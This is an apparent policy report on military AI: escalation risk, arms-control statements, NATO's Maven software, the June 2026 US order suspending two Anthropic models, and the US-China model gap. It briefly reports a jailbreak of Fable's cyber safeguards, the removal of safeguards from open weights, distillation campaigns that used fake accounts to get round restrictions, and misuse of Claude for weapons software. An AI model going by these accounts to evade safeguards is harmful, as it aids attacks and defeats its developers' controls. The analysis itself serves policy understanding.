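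The data have three weaknesses as a guide to the present. They include only operations that became public. They come from a time when each sophisticated operation needed scarce experts, a need that AI is now reducing. They also end before the United States loosened its rules on cyber attacks in 2018. Under Barack Obama, several departments had to review an attack in advance, while Donald Trump gave the military more freedom to act. According to the Cato Institute study, this change would make escalation more likely.

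The pattern has broadly held so far. No publicly known cyber attack has started a war between states since 2016, and the hacking in May 2025 had little visible effect on either side's military choices. One partial exception came in 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, though the two were already fighting.

Even with a good record, each operation may carry a small risk that adds up as operations become more frequent. If each operation had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of starting a military conflict, there would be about a 76% chance of getting through 272 operations without one. If AI increased the number to 2,720, that chance would fall to about 7%. The past record is therefore a good reason to expect most AI-assisted spying to pass without a crisis, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks that try to black out a country or disable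 its missile warning system, because states have rarely tried them.

### What rivals have agreed

The clearest agreement between the two leading military AI powers covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024, at a meeting in Peru, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar statements, all but Israel and North Korea.

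These statements rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but they leave room for AI almost everywhere else. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon's JADC2 effort aims, among other things, to integrate nuclear command and communications. A president could make the final decision alone after software had chosen which warnings to show, rated their reliability and listed the possible responses. That would be consistent with the statements, but the president might have little independent basis for rejecting the software's advice.

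The United States and China made little public progress on military AI in 2025. The agreement between Trump and Xi that Bessent described in November 2026 sounds broader, since it concerns military AI decisions in general. But if his summary is exact, it may be weaker, because a person who has a few seconds to approve a target is involved in the decision without really controlling it.

Wider agreements have lost support from the strongest powers. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024; China and Russia had not. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, states should train people to understand what their AI systems can do and to reduce automation bias.

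A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has moved in the same direction:

| Summit | Support for the final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 countries | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, Spain, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

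The countries that signed in Spain included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Their promises may improve how they test AI and train their forces, but don't limit the rivalry between the United States and China.

Verification would be difficult even if both governments wanted a binding treaty. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked the same. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No similar instrument can show whether a military model will behave safely. An inspector might watch an officer approve every launch in an exercise, but a software update could remove the approval step the next day. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes faster than diplomats usually negotiate, and that private companies build most of it.

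Even the older system of nuclear inspections is shrinking. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

More modest measures can reduce the danger without requiring anyone to inspect a model. India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites every year under an agreement not to attack them, and they used their military hotline to end the fighting in 2025. Rivals could tell each other which kinds of AI they keep out of nuclear command, report serious accidents, and agree on how to signal that a drone has malfunctioned. A government could lie about any of this, but a call explaining an accident can still be useful, even between enemies, if the other side has time to answer it before its own systems respond.

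## How allies share and withhold military AI

NATO's headquarters now run AI software from an American company, while several members are trying to avoid depending on that company. These facts fit both the view that AI binds allies together and the view that it strains them. Since 2023, allies have connected their headquarters and warning systems fairly smoothly, but have quarrelled much more over who controls the software and models.

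### NATO's common software

NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for the command that runs its operations. DefenseScoop reported that NATO finalised the contract on March 25, 2025, only six months after outlining what it needed. NATO did not disclose the price, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Acquires Maven For Military Planning And Operations Office*.

Janes (2026) reported that by March 2026 Maven was in place at NATO's joint headquarters in Brunssum, the Netherlands, and that the joint headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, expected to start integrating it in April or May. NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22, meaning it met all the command's requirements. A NATO security board also cleared it for the alliance's classified network.

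NATO has tried to keep control of the Maven Smart System. In *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026), the American colonel who directs the project says that NATO owns the system and keeps the data on its own servers. NATO added more than 50 applications during 2025. The software can use models from several companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. If NATO runs copies of these models on its own machines, their makers cannot switch them off remotely, though they could refuse to supply the next version.

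NATO has published little about what Maven has achieved. A German general said that during the alliance's Steadfast Deterrence exercise, which ended in May 2026, the software automated the script and the simulated enemy's responses. That saves the organizers work, but it does not show that a headquarters using Maven can find targets sooner or keep working under jamming.

Maven also does not automatically reach the forces that a NATO headquarters would command, because those forces belong to the members. Poland signed a contract for its own version in November 2026, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*. Several other European armed forces already use Maven, but Germany and France have not adopted it, according to Gray (2026) in *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system*.

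A common system at headquarters can still help members that reject it for themselves. Six countries with six different systems need 15 links to connect every pair directly, but only six if each connects to NATO's system instead. This works only if everyone follows the same standards for formatting and labelling data. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, written before NATO bought Maven, pointed out that the alliance had no means of enforcing its AI standards.

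### The slower move to multi-domain operations

NATO has changed its software faster than it has changed how it fights. Calcagno's February 2026 collection describes NATO's adoption of multi-domain operations (MDO) as a "work in progress". Members are still developing a shared understanding of MDO and have not yet tested it in a real operation. The collection recommends that NATO accept some fragmentation as a normal part of changing the military cultures of 32 countries.

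NATO's own tools show the same gap. *Three ACT Initiatives Turning Innovation into Operational Capability* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, March 2026) describes three of them. NATO and its members were already using two, a maritime availability database and a system for air-to-air refuelling, each of which serves one kind of task. The third, MEDUSA, is meant to combine data from sensors in several domains and was still in development.

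Some NATO members are building their own multi-domain networks. Italy plans the Michelangelo Security Dome, which would connect sensors and weapons across the domains and would be the country's first such network on this scale. Leonardo, the Italian arms company behind the project, also supported Calcagno's study, which may help explain why the collection describes the project with confidence. National networks could give NATO more sensors and weapons to connect, but each could also become another system whose data needs translating for allies.

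Governments also have to decide in advance what their commanders may do with shared information. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) recommends that allies agree on which AI-enabled attacks would trigger a response and delegate authority for cases that leave no time to consult. The study was a joint project with the office of NATO's chief scientist, so its recommendation suggests that the allies have not yet settled these questions.

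Experts at a workshop for the study considered an imaginary attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare to missile strikes or cyber operations, and thought a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics would be unacceptable. This suggests that allied experts can agree on which responses are most and least acceptable. It is weaker evidence of whether 32 governments would agree quickly on a missile strike, where delay would matter most.

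### AUKUS: successful trials, little proof from service

Australia, Britain and the United States have exchanged AI models as well as intelligence. In April 2023, at a trial in southern England, they operated air and ground drones from all three countries as one swarm. They swapped models and retrained some while the drones were in the air. In a later trial in South Australia, they tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack.

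These trials support the claim that AI can bring allies closer together. A model that one country trains can run on another's drone within the same exercise, which is much harder to arrange with an engine or a missile. But a trial gives engineers time to prepare the connections, so its success does not show that ordinary units can do the same in a war. The three navies' shared software for hunting submarines is closer to everyday military work, but they have good reason to keep its results secret.

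In 2024 the United States also exempted most defence trade with Australia and Britain, its AUKUS partners, from export licences. This removed one of the main complaints about AUKUS, that American paperwork slowed joint projects even when all three governments wanted them. The exemption made what happened to Britain in June 2026 more surprising.

### Warnings and missiles in the Indo-Pacific

Japan, South Korea and the United States have shared warnings of North Korean missile launches in real time since December 2023. South Korean radars are close enough to see a missile soon after launch, while the curve of the Earth hides it from Japanese radars until it has climbed higher. Japan's radars can then follow the later part of a flight over the sea. Japan and South Korea have often distrusted each other, so their sharing of this data is good evidence that a common threat can overcome old quarrels.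 Warnings are among the easiest things for allies to share, because receiving one doesn't commit a country to fire.

Sharing data for attacks is at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the US Army's I Corps tested AI tools in a simulated battle across the South China Sea, using live data and units in Australia, Hawaii, Alaska and elsewhere. Lacdan (2026), in *LANPAC 2026*, reports that in May, Army leaders discussing the Pacific still listed data interoperability among allies as something they would need. The exercise is stronger evidence that the Army can connect distant units than that allies can find targets for one another.

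The United States has had more visible success in bringing missiles to allied territory. It sent a Typhon missile launcher to the northern Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and kept it there afterwards, despite Chinese protests. In September 2025 it brought Typhon to Japan for the first time, also for an exercise, and removed it that November. China and Russia objected to the deployment.

The Philippines therefore accepted a longer commitment than Japan did, at least in these first deployments. It has an active dispute with China at sea and few long-range missiles, so it has more to gain from American ones. Both governments accepted the risk of becoming targets, which fits the view that allies will approve more kinds of action in advance. But letting a launcher into the country does not commit a government to letting American commanders fire it at Chinese ships or bases during a war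 over Taiwan.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has a record of drones and jammers working against each other in a large war, which its richer partners cannot easily buy. By the end of 2024, one Ukrainian system had collected about 2 million hours of drone video. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just become defence minister, said that allies would be able to train AI models on Ukraine's combat data. He had earlier described the data as one of Ukraine's "cards" in negotiations.

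Ukraine can lose bargaining power by sharing its battlefield data, because an ally that has copied the data no longer needs to ask for it. To prevent this, Ukraine can let partners train models on Ukrainian computers and take away only the finished models. Partners also have a reason to keep cooperating because Russian troops change their camouflage, jammers and drones every few months, so a model trained on last year's video needs new video to stay useful.

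Training data carries over poorly between domains, so the footage should help Poland or Estonia more than Japan. Ukraine's experience of testing and updating software under fire may be easier for others to apply.

Ukraine remains vulnerable because it depends on its partners, even though it has something to offer them. Gray reports that Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive for the Starshield limits of October 2026 because the limits followed Donald Trump's demand that Ukraine stop attacking Russian oil refineries. The disruptions that Ukraine reported in November affected the whole front line, according to The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*. If the officials were right, access to a satellite service became a way to influence which targets a partner could attack.

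### The order of June 12, 2026

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could also cut off access to AI models. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control order covering its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released days earlier. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both models became available again on July 1.

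The government cited national security, but the order gave no details. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyber attacks. Anthropic said the method essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company has an interest in playing down the danger.

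The order made no exception for allies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order covered foreign governments and companies as well as individuals. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Britain lost access to Fable even though its AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before the launch.

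#### What allied users lost

Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that most allied users lost only Fable, because Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to about 50 organisations. Anthropic's older models kept working, so customers could use those or switch to another company. Key (2026) warned that British companies building products on American models would fall behind American rivals if such orders became common, and that American companies might hire fewer people in London.

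The direct military damage was probably small. Most armed forces take months to approve new software, so few could have come to depend on models that were only days old. Cyber defenders had more to lose. DW describes a letter in which more than 170 technology executives argued that the order took away defenders' strongest tools while China's abilities were advancing quickly. An ally that expects new models to help repair its networks has to plan for weeks without them, possibly during a crisis.

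The order showed allies how quickly Washington could cut off their access to the models, and that a good relationship would not exempt them. It was not a clear case of leverage, since Washington asked them for nothing in return and American users lost the models too. But a government that had never considered threatening an ally's access now knows that it can, and the ally knows this too.

#### Arguments over trusted partners

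G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced AI models at their summit that month, according to the Grenada Chronicle. A European Commission spokesman said no solution should be "discriminatory against partners". The Biden administration had briefly introduced a similar system of tiers for AI chips in early 2025, which caused some unease among allies.

Such a scheme could make access more dependable for the countries on the list. It would also create new disputes over which countries belong on it, and Washington could still remove a country. To reassure allies, the scheme would need rules on how much notice a country would get before removal and whether it could keep using models it already had.

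Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the order with Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013, when Kerry was acting US commerce secretary. After the revelations, many Europeans began looking for alternatives to American technology, and some of the distrust lasted even after the Obama administration changed its surveillance rules. Kerry argues that the order likewise treats allies as adversaries and pushes them to respond in kind. The comparison suggests that some distrust remained after the models were restored on July 1.

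At the same time, the American administration wants other countries to adopt American AI, and 24 governments have joined its Pax Silica declaration on secure supply chains for AI. An ally deciding whether to rely on American models therefore has to judge whether the United States will share or withhold them in the next crisis.

### Europe looks for a second supplier

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, concluded from the June order that "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). If, for example, a supplier has a 5% chance of cutting off a customer in any year, a country with one supplier has about a 40% chance of losing access at least once in ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). With two independent suppliers that each carry this risk, its chance of losing both in the same year is about 2.5% over the decade. Two American companies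 would not give it this protection, because one order from Washington could stop both.

French leaders reacted most sharply. Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. In July, Macron and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, promised to develop a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, starting from a French system called Arcadia (Stanciuc (2026), in *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*). By September, German officials worried in internal notes that Arcadia would replace dependence on the United States with dependence on France (Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*).

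By November 2026 the main European choices looked like this, according to Gray, Adamowski and The Jerusalem Post:

| Buyer | Choice | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| NATO headquarters | Maven | In use; fully capable since June 2026 |
| Poland | Maven | Contract signed by November 30, 2026 |
| France | Arcadia, with several suppliers | Field version by mid-2027 |
| Germany | A domestic or other European system; Palantir not on the shortlist | Deployment from 2027 |
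| Netherlands | Replace its Palantir software with a European alternative | Within two years |

The Netherlands already uses Palantir's software, so it must see dependence as a serious problem if it is paying to replace a working system. Poland, which borders both Russia and Ukraine, made the opposite choice. It may prefer proven software now to greater independence in 2028.

Independence can also mean weaker performance. Europe has no exact equivalent of Palantir in scale or experience, some officials told Reuters in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post. NATO's top commander, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, said he had yet to find anything else that combined such varied data as flexibly. A person familiar with Germany's plans said the systems under consideration should do about 80% of what the country needs within a year. Germany would give up little if the remaining 20% is a set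 of rarely used planning tools, but if it is the connection to NATO's headquarters, German forces could be slower when they need to fight beside allies.

European companies are competing for this business, including the German firm Helsing, which launched military intelligence software called Clarity in November. But the Dutch procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said that Europe's knowledge of AI and military decision-making was "very fragmented". If five countries each bought a slightly different system from a domestic company, they would depend less on Washington but might also work together less well.

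#### Whether Palantir has a kill switch

Palantir's European head, Louis Mosley, told Reuters in October that neither the company nor the US government could switch off Maven once a customer had bought it. That may well be true of software on NATO's own servers, but military software can also lose its value slowly without updates. If Russia introduces a new decoy and the supplier provides no update, the system will still run but keep misidentifying the decoy.

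Germany was as concerned about who could access its data as about whether a supplier could switch the software off. In April the head of its cyber command called it "inconceivable" that a private company's employees should have access to the country's military database. Mosley replied that customers could run the system without Palantir staff, and that any staff involved would be cleared citizens of the country concerned. This is a reasonable answer about daily access, but it does not help a customer that lacks the engineers to maintain the software alone.

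#### Models and computing power

Europe will find it easier to build command software than to match American AI models. Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo economic institute, estimated in June that Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Fuest wants more data centres, chip factories and power supplies. The European Union launched a "tech sovereignty" initiative in early June, before the order against Anthropic.

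Other countries have similar plans. Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects. Many of these projects will not produce a frontier model, but not all of them need to, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. If Washington cut off access to the newest models, a country could keep its headquarters working by running an older or openly available model on its own machines. Kerry also argues that no country, including the United States and China, can build every part of AI alone. A dependable fallback is therefore a more realistic goal than complete independence.

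### What Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange

Kempkey and colleagues write that America's rivals also share military knowledge, through a network that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already run. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since records began in 1946, which gives these countries many chances to learn.

The exchange of drones and soldiers is well documented. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones in 2022 and helped it build them in Russia. North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight Ukraine from late 2024, and they learned to deal with drones and jamming that their army had never encountered. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone that used AI to find targets and carried a Chinese-made computer with an American Nvidia chip. Russia had evidently combined foreign parts into a useful weapon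 without needing their makers' help in battle.

There is less public evidence about AI models and training data, but soldiers can bring home useful skills without either. In the part of their study on armed groups, Kempkey and colleagues conclude that fighters have so far taken human skills from war zones rather than knowledge of AI. Much of what North Korean troops learned in Russia may also be human skills.

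China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have promised one another less than Dolan's description of a coordinated "axis of adversaries" implies. Russia and North Korea signed a treaty in 2024 that commits each to help the other if attacked, and North Korean troops have fought for Russia. Russia's 2025 treaty with Iran contains no such promise. Neither Russia nor China sent forces to defend Iran when Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025, or in the longer war of 2026.

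MDO requires much closer cooperation between allies than trade and advice do. One country's sensor must pass a target to another country's weapon within minutes, which takes compatible networks, a common plan and permission to strike. China and Russia hold naval exercises and fly bomber patrols together, but the four countries have no known common headquarters or targeting network. They supply and teach one another, but only Russia and North Korea have fought as allies.

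Loose ties still have advantages. If Russia learns how to hide launchers from AI software, it can tell Iran without connecting any networks or agreeing on a doctrine. No member needs the others' consent to strike, and because they share no system, none can disable one that the others rely on. The United States could therefore face four opponents that adapt quickly to its methods, even though they cannot combine their forces as NATO hopes to.

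### Pakistan and its Chinese equipment

Pakistan may be closer to multi-domain cooperation with China than Russia is. China supplied about 81% of Pakistan's arms imports from 2020 to 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. When the same country builds the fighters, the missiles and many of the sensors, its engineers can design them to work together. Pakistan therefore avoids much of the difficulty NATO has in connecting incompatible systems.

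China may also have supplied information during the fighting of May 2025. Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, the deputy chief of India's army, said in July 2025 that Pakistan had received live Chinese data on important Indian positions. Pakistan's army chief denied that it had outside help. If Singh was right, Chinese sensors and Pakistani weapons formed at least part of a kill chain across two countries. No public evidence shows how quickly the data arrived or whether it led to a strike.

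China has not promised to fight for Pakistan, so even this would be closer to a supplier helping a customer than to an alliance with a common plan. Like Europe, Pakistan depends on its main weapons supplier for updates and spare parts. Beijing could withhold them in a crisis it wanted to end.

### Which predictions hold up

Politics explains some of the strain among US allies. Washington has been cutting its forces in Europe and arguing with European leaders about many issues besides AI, so some allies would have wanted more independence anyway. But AI also gave Washington a reason to withhold technology that ordinary politics would not have. Politics does not easily explain the June order, which concerned two AI models, came from worry about what those models could do, and covered Britain as fully as countries with which Washington was quarrelling.

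| Area | Record up to early December 2026 | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Shared missile warnings in north-east Asia; common software at NATO headquarters; Ukraine's offer of combat data | Mostly that AI binds allies |
| Models | A 19-day cutoff with no exception for allies; France, Germany and the Netherlands seeking European software | Mostly that AI strains them |
| Joint exercises | AUKUS countries swapped models in a trial; few published results under jamming | Weakly that AI binds allies |
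| Consent | The Philippines hosts US launchers; NATO still needs agreed thresholds for responding | Mixed |
| Crises | No large war has tested an AI-linked alliance | Neither |
| Forgeries | The best-known cases involve rivals rather than allies | Neither |
| Deterrence | Russia has not attacked a NATO member, but it had not done so before NATO bought Maven either | Neither |

There is least evidence about joint decisions in a crisis, which would matter most in a war. NATO could learn a good deal about them from exercises. It could give real ministers a target that will move in 40 minutes, jam some of the communication links, and record how long each government takes to answer, first with the AI software and then without it. If governments took just as long to answer without it, the software at headquarters would have done little to speed up the alliance.

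## How large is the lead, and how long does it last?

Allies worry about losing access to American AI models because those models are the best in the world, but most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models only three to eight months behind. China is probably years behind in making advanced chips. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of which country gets new AI to its forces sooner, though that may matter most in a war.

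### Measuring the gap in models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. American companies have made every leading model on the index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April 2026. Comparing American and Chinese trends over time, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. It used results from 35 models and 16 sets of tests to estimate each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, δ. A model solves a task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it has an even chance when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 200 more points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored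 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics competition, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but only 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can train for published tests, sometimes unintentionally. *How far behind are open models?* similarly finds that models anyone can download trail by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to military use, because models will not have been trained on an enemy's network either.

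Estimates of the lead also depend on how it is calculated. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a better one scores 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 110 in October. The lag is nine months measured from January's model, three months from July's, and six months from the point where a straight line between them reaches 110. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers smooth lines for this reason.

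Some widely quoted figures make the gap look smaller. According to Stanford University's AI Index, as quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) traces that figure to Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between two answers and showed a gap of 17% in 2023. A small gap in votes can coexist with a lag of several months, because voters often cannot tell which of two good answers came from the stronger model.

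After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in a ranking for designing web pages. British and American government testers then tried it on cyber attacks, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step break-in, while the best American models reached 28.5. In tests on 41 known software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how an attack on a real military network would go.

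Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. Released in October, it passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one independent index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). AISI found it level with Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, which suggests a lag of about four months in cyber attack (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By early December, it was again 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

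| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber attack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one closed American model | 93 days |

These comparisons cover only released models. American and Chinese companies may both have stronger unreleased models, and the testers cannot say which side has held back more.

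### Chips and military adoption

The figures for chips are much rougher. American experts think China is probably years behind in making the most advanced chips, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). They put the gap in models at six months or less. Both figures are judgements rather than test results. Clemens Fuest estimates that the United States also leads in computing power, with five times as much AI infrastructure as China.

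A country can be far behind in chips and only months behind in models because the computing power needed to reach any given level of capability falls over time. If it falls fivefold each year, a country with a fifth of its rival's computing power could match last year's best model without copying anything. The country could do better by putting more of its chips into one project.

There is no numerical estimate of the lead in military adoption. The American record is uneven. A Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, but Kane and Chaudhry found that security approval can take more than a year. Four days may be the time needed to make a model available on a network that already has approval, and a brigade would probably need longer to start planning with it.

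The public evidence about China is mostly research papers, some of which used old models. In 2025, a Chinese military intelligence unit published work that relied on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. Researchers may publish late or keep their best work secret, so papers reveal little about what troops have, and this example does not show that Chinese forces are three years behind.

### Open models and distillation

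China's open releases do more to shrink the American lead over Russia or Iran than over China itself, because they give other governments models they can run themselves. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model, change it or remove its safeguards. Franzen gives its size as 3 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, storing the model takes 3,000 gigabytes of memory, or about 22 chips with 141 gigabytes each, which many governments could afford. Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

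In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, saves the answers and often the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to produce similar output. This can save a great deal of money. Elbaum cites Stanford researchers who in 2023 spent about $600 to get a model to follow instructions well. That paid only for the last step, since they started from Meta's Llama, which had cost $82,000 to train.

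In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and said DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million training cost excluded the cost of data it had taken this way. They were more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

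Anthropic's own report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It also accuses SenseTime and Xiaomi, which the agencies did not name. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in tighter controls, but its figures are specific enough for the companies to dispute.

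A Chinese embassy spokesman called the September accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had earlier accused Washington of "hegemonism" and said American companies did the same. Moonshot denied that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. The Chinese government is right that distillation is common and often legitimate, but that does not rebut the more serious charge that Chinese companies used fake accounts to get round American companies' restrictions.

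It is still unclear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A count of exchanges measures the effort put into distillation but not how much the new model learned. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice. DeepSeek's scores on private tests could be weaker because copying transfers some skills better than others, but ordinary training for public tests could also explain the gap.

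Distillation can also expose secrets from the copier's side. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers. One of Moonshot's customers, probably linked to the PLA, uploaded footage from cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. The customer thought a Chinese model was analysing the footage, but it went to Anthropic, an American company.

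### What Chinese military researchers did with American models

*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a July 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own. A military intelligence unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified work, so it had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model could then run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at a university with close ties to the arms industry used Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for software that monitors social media.

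Some other cases are less clearly about copying the United States. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it could run on a drone without a radio link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar to recognise targets in simulated naval operations. Reuters does not say that either started from an American model. Any army with small computers in its drones has a reason to compress its models, so a count of papers on distillation would overstate how much China is taking from the United States.

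The papers also don't show what the PLA has put into service. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, says in *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) that distillation transfers selected abilities rather than "achieving independence from frontier AI". The article also describes Chinese military researchers studying how to stop others from distilling their models, so they evidently think those models are worth protecting.

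A rival can also use the American model directly instead of copying it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* summarises two cases that Anthropic found. One user, probably linked to a Chinese arms maker, had Claude help draft a specification for a system that shoots at incoming torpedoes. Another used it to write about 16 pieces of software for attacking air defences, with a default scenario that at one point listed 12 targets in Taiwan. Such users have no lag, at least until the company notices and bans them. Anthropic found no weapons work on its most capable models.

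### Smuggled chips and copied tactics

The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced chips to China in 2022. Smugglers can get around the rules by buying chips through companies in other countries and sending them on to China. Good figures on this trade are scarce because both buyers and sellers hide it.

Smuggled chips may narrow the gap by less than their number suggests. Suppose smuggling raises a Chinese project's computing power by 20%. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls fivefold each year, the project would reach that capability about six weeks sooner (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.11 years). Doubling its computing power would save about five months. Smuggling would therefore have to be very large to close the gap alone, though six weeks is about a third of a four-month lag.

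Armies can copy battlefield tactics without any chips. Russia was first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale, and Ukraine now relies on them too. The United States modelled its LUCAS attack drone on Iran's Shahed. A tactic is easy to copy when the enemy can see it and cheap parts are enough. The software that picked the target is much harder to copy, because a video of the strike shows little of it. American advantages in such software should last longer, but a rival that watched the Iran campaign could still learn what to hide and which links to jam.

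### What can preserve a lead

Chip controls work best against activities that need the most computing power, such as training new models from scratch and running many copies of a finished one. If China had models as good as America's but a fifth of the chips, and each AI agent searching for software flaws needed the same computing power, the United States could run five agents for every Chinese one. Elbaum argues that distillation makes the controls insufficient. This is right about training, but a distilled model still needs chips to run on. The main argument against the controls is that they give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chip industry, which would shorten the American lead later even though the controls lengthen it now.

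Secrecy can prevent distillation at an earlier stage, because distilling a model requires access to it. Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place officials inside AI companies and arrange exclusive use of models with important new abilities for a period before their public release. The companies would lose sales during that period, and allies would have another reason to feel shut out.

Protecting one model can push copiers towards another. By Anthropic's account, Z.ai tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. Secrecy therefore works only if most of the leading companies take part. The three US agencies also suggested that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. But a wrongly suspected customer would also get worse answers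 and would have no way to know.

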